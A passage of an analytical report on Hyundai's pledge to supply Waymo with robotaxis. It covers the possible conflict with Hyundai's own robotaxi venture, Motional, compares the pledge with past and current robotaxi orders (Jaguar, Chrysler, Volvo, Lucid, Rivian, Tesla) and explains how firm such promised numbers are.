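Hyundai's executive chair, Chung Euisun, responded on 3 December, the day after the failed test. "It is true that we are lagging behind," he told reporters at the opening of an electric-car factory in Ulsan. He blamed slow cooperation between the group's hardware and software engineers, who had different ways of thinking. Nam reported that Chung expected the group to catch up in two years.

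The promise is clearer in that paraphrase than in Chung's own words. In the quote, he predicted that self-driving cars would be more common in "two to two and a half years", that safety and consumer organizations would start rating them, and that Hyundai would need to do well.

Chung's date, two and a half years from December 2026, is the middle of 2029, but Atria isn't due in ordinary cars until the second half of that year. If Hyundai does catch up by Chung's date, it will be selling cars that drive with Nvidia's software. Park says the group could move faster but chose 2029 to avoid rushing out an immature system. That is a sensible reason to wait, but Tesla already offers its supervised system in South Korea in limited form.

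Refusing to build cars for Waymo wouldn't help Hyundai finish Atria sooner, because the work mostly needs factory space and mechanical engineers. If Hyundai refused, Waymo could buy more cars from Toyota or, if Congress allows it, from Zeekr. Even the larger reported order is only around 0.5% of Hyundai's revenue, so it wouldn't make Hyundai dependent on Waymo. But if robotaxis later replaced many private cars and Hyundai still had no competitive system of its own, it would have to compete for Waymo's orders mainly on price.

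### Is it a conflict to supply Waymo and compete with it?

Owning Motional gives Hyundai a conflict of interest, although a small one while Motional has only a handful of cars in service. Hyundai is helping Waymo grow in the same business, and in one of the same cities, where it hopes Motional will succeed. It will also learn in advance how many cars Waymo wants and when, information that would be useful to a competitor.

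The chip industry, from which Hyundai took the word "foundry", has the same problem. Taiwan's TSMC, the largest chip foundry, reassures its customers by not selling chips of its own design. Hyundai's position is closer to that of Samsung, which competes in phones with some of the companies it makes chips for and still finds customers.

For now Hyundai has good reason to treat Waymo well. If parts ran short and it had to choose between 500 cars for Waymo and 50 for Motional, favouring Motional would put a much larger contract at risk. Hyundai's incentives could change if Motional grew to thousands of cars. Waymo can protect itself by writing delivery dates and penalties into the contract and by keeping its other suppliers.

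Hyundai cooperates more closely with Motional than with Waymo. Major told George that Motional's robotaxi "comes off a Hyundai production line, fully integrated", while Waymo's cars need a second factory. She presents this as Motional's advantage over other robotaxi companies. It also suggests that Hyundai sees Motional as a long-term project rather than one to give up for Waymo.

As of 5 December 2026, no Hyundai executive was known to have publicly addressed whether supplying Waymo conflicts with running Motional. Muñoz talks about Waymo as a customer and a use for the factory, and Chung talks about catching up in self-driving. Those aims are compatible as long as the market has room for several robotaxi companies. If it has room for only one or two, Hyundai will have helped equip Motional's strongest competitor.

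Hyundai's rivals Autonomous A2Z and RideFlux already depend on it for their test cars in Gwangju. *반년 늦어진 광주 자율주행 실증도시* (이석훈, 2026) reports that late deliveries from Hyundai disrupted the project, with a delay of half a year. The start-ups had to keep paying engineers and field staff in the meantime. There is no sign that Hyundai held the cars back on purpose, and its own tests in the city are late too.

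## What became of other large robotaxi orders?

Waymo has twice before announced plans for tens of thousands of cars, and both times it took only a small fraction of them. In 2018 it said it would add up to 20,000 Jaguar I-Paces and up to 62,000 Chrysler Pacifica minivans, but it ended up with roughly 4,000 of the Jaguars and probably well under 2,000 of the minivans. Some of today's robotaxi orders have firmer contracts, but there is no public evidence that Hyundai's does.

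### Waymo's orders in 2018

Waymo and Jaguar announced their deal on 27 March 2018. Jaguar Land Rover (2018) wrote that "up to 20,000 vehicles" would join Waymo's fleet in the first two years of production, with driverless service from 2020. Fortune (2018) described Jaguar as having "essentially locked in" a customer and a large order. That overstated the commitment, because "up to 20,000" sets no minimum purchase.

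The Chrysler announcement followed on 31 May. Fiat Chrysler had delivered 600 Pacificas since mid-2016 and now planned to supply up to 62,000, an increase WardsAuto called 100-fold. Deliveries were to begin in late 2018, but Fortune (2018) reported that Waymo gave no details of the terms or of when it would receive all the vans.

Waymo received its last Jaguar in early 2025. Waymo's May 2026 recall filing listed 3,871 cars with the fifth-generation system, which it built around the I-Pace. Allowing for a few scrapped cars, Waymo took about a fifth of the maximum order, over about seven years instead of two.

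Neither Waymo nor Chrysler appears to have published a final count of the minivans, but Waymo's whole fleet numbered in the hundreds when it retired them in 2023. Even 2,000 minivans would have been 3% of 62,000.

The shortfall came mainly because the software took longer than Waymo expected. Waymo opened its paid service in Phoenix in December 2018 with people behind the wheel, and it didn't offer driverless rides to the general public until October 2020. Until then, adding vans meant adding drivers, and with two shifts a day, 62,000 Pacificas would have needed 124,000 drivers.

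Waymo also expected each car to make far more trips than its cars do now. John Krafcik, its chief executive at the time, said that the Jaguars could in theory provide a million trips a day, or 50 per car. In autumn 2026, Waymo's cars averaged about 18 trips a day. At that rate, it would need more than 55,000 cars to provide a million.

The two orders ended for different reasons. Waymo stopped needing Pacificas once it had moved to the Jaguar and the fifth-generation system. It eventually had a use for thousands of Jaguars, but several years later than planned, and by then Jaguar was ending production of the model.

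### Volvo and Uber

An even closer precedent for Hyundai's promise is Volvo's announcement in November 2017 that it would supply Uber with "tens of thousands" of cars between 2019 and 2021. Press reports put the maximum at 24,000. Volvo and Uber planned to divide the work much as Hyundai and Waymo do now.

In March 2018, about a week before the Jaguar announcement, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped testing for months, and in December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving division to the start-up Aurora. Volvo had developed the car it promised, but Uber had never opened a driverless service with it.

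These three cases are too few to give a reliable success rate. They involve only two buyers, and all date from a period when most of the industry was too optimistic. Still, none came close to the number of cars announced, and in all three the carmaker could build the cars faster than the customer could learn to operate them.

### Carmakers that ran their own services

General Motors bought the self-driving start-up Cruise in 2016 and spent more than $10 billion on it. In 2021, GM told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. Cruise recalled its driverless fleet of 950 cars in November 2023.

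Cruise's collapse began with a crash on 2 October 2023. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise didn't properly disclose the dragging to regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October, and the company later admitted to submitting a false report to a federal investigation.

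Cruise's software had made a serious mistake, but the company lost its permits partly because regulators no longer trusted what it told them. Cruise never fully recovered, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. GM moved the work into driver assistance.

Cruise had also planned to use the Origin, a van without a steering wheel or pedals. General Motors stopped work on it in July 2024, partly because it wasn't clear whether federal regulators would allow it. Even a manufacturer with an exemption from the safety standards was limited by law at the time to 2,500 such vehicles a year. Hyundai doesn't have this problem because the Ioniq 5 keeps its ordinary controls.

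Argo AI failed without a comparable crash. Ford committed $1 billion to the start-up in 2017, and Volkswagen later contributed a package worth $2.6 billion. Ford had hoped to have driverless cars in ride-hailing service by 2021. Argo failed to attract new investors, and the two companies closed it in October 2022. Ford took a $2.7 billion charge.

Ford had concluded that driverless cars were a long way from making money at scale, and that it could buy the technology later instead of developing it. Volkswagen stopped funding Argo but continued to develop a driverless van with the Israeli company Mobileye. So Argo's closure is better evidence about how long investors were willing to wait than about whether its technology worked.

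Hyundai still runs this risk with Motional, but much less of it with Waymo, because Waymo pays for the software. If Waymo gave up, Hyundai would lose the order and whatever it had spent adapting the Ioniq 5, but it wouldn't absorb $10 billion of development costs.

### How firm is a promised number?

An "up to" number is a maximum. A target is what a company hopes to achieve, and missing it usually has no consequence beyond some embarrassment. A binding purchase requires the buyer to pay for a minimum quantity.

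Suppose a robotaxi company turns out to need *Q* cars. If the contract has a maximum *U* and no minimum, then

cars sold = the smaller of *Q* and *U*

If the contract instead has an unconditional minimum *M* and the buyer honours it, then

cars sold = the larger of *Q* and *M*

With the Jaguar, *U* was 20,000 and *Q* turned out to be about 4,000, so Waymo bought about that many. A carmaker would want a minimum order, but Waymo didn't, because a minimum of 20,000 would have left it with 16,000 cars it couldn't use, or a large bill for refusing them.

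Real contracts are usually in between, because the minimum applies only if the carmaker meets certain conditions. An option is weaker still, because it lets the buyer ask for more cars later, sometimes at a price not yet agreed.

### Lucid, Nuro and Uber

Uber's agreement with Lucid, an American maker of luxury electric cars, has the clearest published minimum order. Lucid builds the car, the Californian company Nuro supplies the driving system, and Uber provides the passengers.

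In July 2025 Uber said only that it "aims to deploy" 20,000 or more Lucid vehicles over six years (Lucid, 2025). In April 2026 Uber and Lucid raised the total to at least 35,000, which Lucid (2026) called a purchase commitment.

According to Lucid's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the American securities regulator, Uber and its chosen fleet operators must buy at least 25,000 of Lucid's planned midsize cars in the six years after production starts. Lucid hopes to start production in late 2028, which would mean a minimum average of about 4,200 cars a year until late 2034. The remaining 10,000 cars are presumably Gravitys, the large SUV in the original plan. If so, the increase from 20,000 cars in the 2025 plan to 35,000 is less impressive than it looks, because half of the original 20,000 have been replaced by cheaper cars that Lucid has yet to build.

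The minimum also applies only if Lucid delivers on time, meets standards for volume and quality, and keeps making the ordinary version of the midsize car. The last condition addresses the problem that ended Waymo's supply of Jaguars, but it protects Uber more than Lucid, because Uber no longer has to buy the robotaxis if the ordinary car sells badly and Lucid drops it.

Lucid may struggle to meet those conditions. *Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory* (Dnistran, 2026) reported that the company built 2,954 cars in the third quarter of 2026, after cutting one of the two shifts at its Arizona factory. At that rate, 35,000 cars would take its entire output for three years.

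Uber is also helping to pay for the cars' development. It has invested $500 million in Lucid and owns 11.5% of the company, according to Electrek (2026). This gives Uber a reason to go through with the order, since cancelling it would hurt the value of its Lucid shares. But it also makes the order weaker evidence of demand than one from a customer with no stake in Lucid.

The service is running slightly late. In April, the companies planned to open it in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2026. Kothari's *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* reports that in November they began testing without anyone behind the wheel, and that paid rides are now due in the first quarter of 2027. The tests involve more than 100 Gravitys, about 0.3% of the promised total.

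### Rivian and Uber

Uber and Rivian announced "up to 50,000" robotaxis in the headline of their March 2026 press release. Uber or its fleet partners are "expected" to buy 10,000 of Rivian's R2 SUVs, with an option to negotiate the purchase of up to 40,000 more from 2030. If Rivian reaches every technical milestone, the companies expect to have "thousands" of the cars in 25 cities by the end of 2031. The number on the road by then will therefore most likely be less than a fifth of the headline figure.

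Part of the deal is binding. Rivian's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) states that Uber has committed to a minimum purchase, but doesn't give the number. Uber will also invest up to $1.25 billion in Rivian, with $300 million at first and another $950 million if Rivian reaches four milestones, some of which require proof that its driving system is good enough. In return, Rivian can't sell its Level 4 cars to Uber's direct competitors for a set period.

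Sriram and Roy (2026), in *Rivian says it’s on track for $250 million Uber funding by year-end*, reported in October that Rivian's chief executive, RJ Scaringe, was "very confident" of reaching the next milestone in 2026 but wouldn't give the criteria. He also described a faster expansion than the one announced in March, from about two cities to about 25 in roughly 18 months.

Rivian has more to do than Hyundai because it must develop the driving system as well as the car. But 10,000 cars is manageable for its factory, since Rivian delivered 19,248 vehicles in the third quarter.

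### Stellantis and Tesla

Stellantis, which Fiat Chrysler became part of in 2021, is trying again with a much smaller number. In October 2025 it announced plans to build cars for Uber with driving software from Nvidia, starting with 5,000. The Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn is to help with the electronics. Stellantis aimed to start production in 2028, so it should deliver few cars before then.

Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel, has no customer comparable to Waymo. Tesla makes the car and runs its own robotaxi service, although it has also talked about selling Cybercabs to others. In October 2024, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said Tesla was aiming to make at least two million Cybercabs a year. Tesla can change that production target without breaking a contract.

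Musk's record on such targets is poor. In April 2019 he predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Tesla did not open its service until June 2025, in Austin, with a small number of Model Ys and an employee in each front passenger seat. Kothari now lists Tesla with Waymo and Zoox among the few companies offering truly driverless paid rides in the United States.

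### Where does Hyundai's promise fit?

The table compares the deals as of 5 December 2026. "Money" means investment in the carmaker, not the price of the cars.

| Deal | Cars promised | Period | Money | Main conditions | Deliveries so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lucid and Nuro with Uber | At least 35,000 | Six years from late 2028 for 25,000 midsize cars | $500 million | Lucid meets volume, quality and delivery terms | More than 100 test cars |
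| Rivian with Uber | 10,000 expected, plus an option to negotiate up to 40,000 | Launch in 2028; option from 2030 | Up to $1.25 billion | Rivian's driving system reaches its milestones | No robotaxis in service |
| Stellantis with Nvidia, Foxconn and Uber | 5,000 at first | Production from 2028 | No public figure | Partners finish developing the car | Production not due yet |
| Tesla Cybercab | At least 2 million a year, as a target | No firm date for that rate | Tesla's own | No outside order | No confirmed total |
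| Hyundai with Waymo | "Tens of thousands" | No public dates | No public figure | No public terms | Test cars; number not public |

As worded, Hyundai's statement is among the weakest of these announcements. It is vaguer than Jaguar's in 2018, which at least gave a maximum number of cars and a time period.

But Hyundai might have a binding contract that it hasn't published. Rivian's agreement with Uber includes a minimum whose size is secret, and its outline is public because American rules require listed companies to report important contracts. Hyundai is listed in Seoul, where a company of its size generally has to announce a supply contract worth at least 2.5% of its yearly revenue. The reported $2.5 billion order would be about 2%, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that there is no binding contract.

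Lucid's order has stronger contractual backing, but Hyundai probably has a better chance of delivering 10,000 robotaxis first. Hyundai already mass-produces the Ioniq 5, while Lucid's midsize robotaxi is at least two years away. Waymo also runs thousands of driverless cars already, while Lucid's customer, Uber, depends on partners that have yet to open a driverless service.

### What has changed since 2018?

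Waymo had no paying passengers when it announced the Jaguar and Chrysler deals. It now provides more than half a million paid rides a week. That is about 7% of the million rides a day that Krafcik had in mind, but it shows that people will pay for driverless rides and that Waymo can run a service in many cities at once. The main uncertainty now is how fast the business can grow.

Waymo can also borrow now. It depended on Alphabet for money in 2018, but in October 2026 lenders lent it $5 billion. They must expect to be repaid, so the loan suggests more confidence in the business than a press release does. It doesn't oblige Waymo to buy from Hyundai, though.

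Debt also makes slow growth more expensive. If Waymo drew the whole $5 billion at an assumed interest rate of 8%, it would owe $400 million a year in interest. That is about $15 a ride at its current rate of about 26 million rides a year, but would be about $3 with 20,000 cars and 130 million rides. Waymo therefore has a stronger financial reason to expand than it had in 2018, and is less able to wait out delays caused by regulators or software problems.

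Waymo can still choose a different car. It has changed models with each recent generation of its driving system, from the Pacifica to the Jaguar and then to the Ojai and the Ioniq 5. It introduced the fifth generation in March 2020 and the sixth in August 2024, about four and a half years later. Another gap of that length would bring a seventh generation in early 2029, around the earliest that Hyundai seems likely to have delivered 20,000 cars. Waymo might well fit the new system to the Ioniq 5, though that car went on sale in 2021 and Hyundai may be preparing to replace it by 2029.
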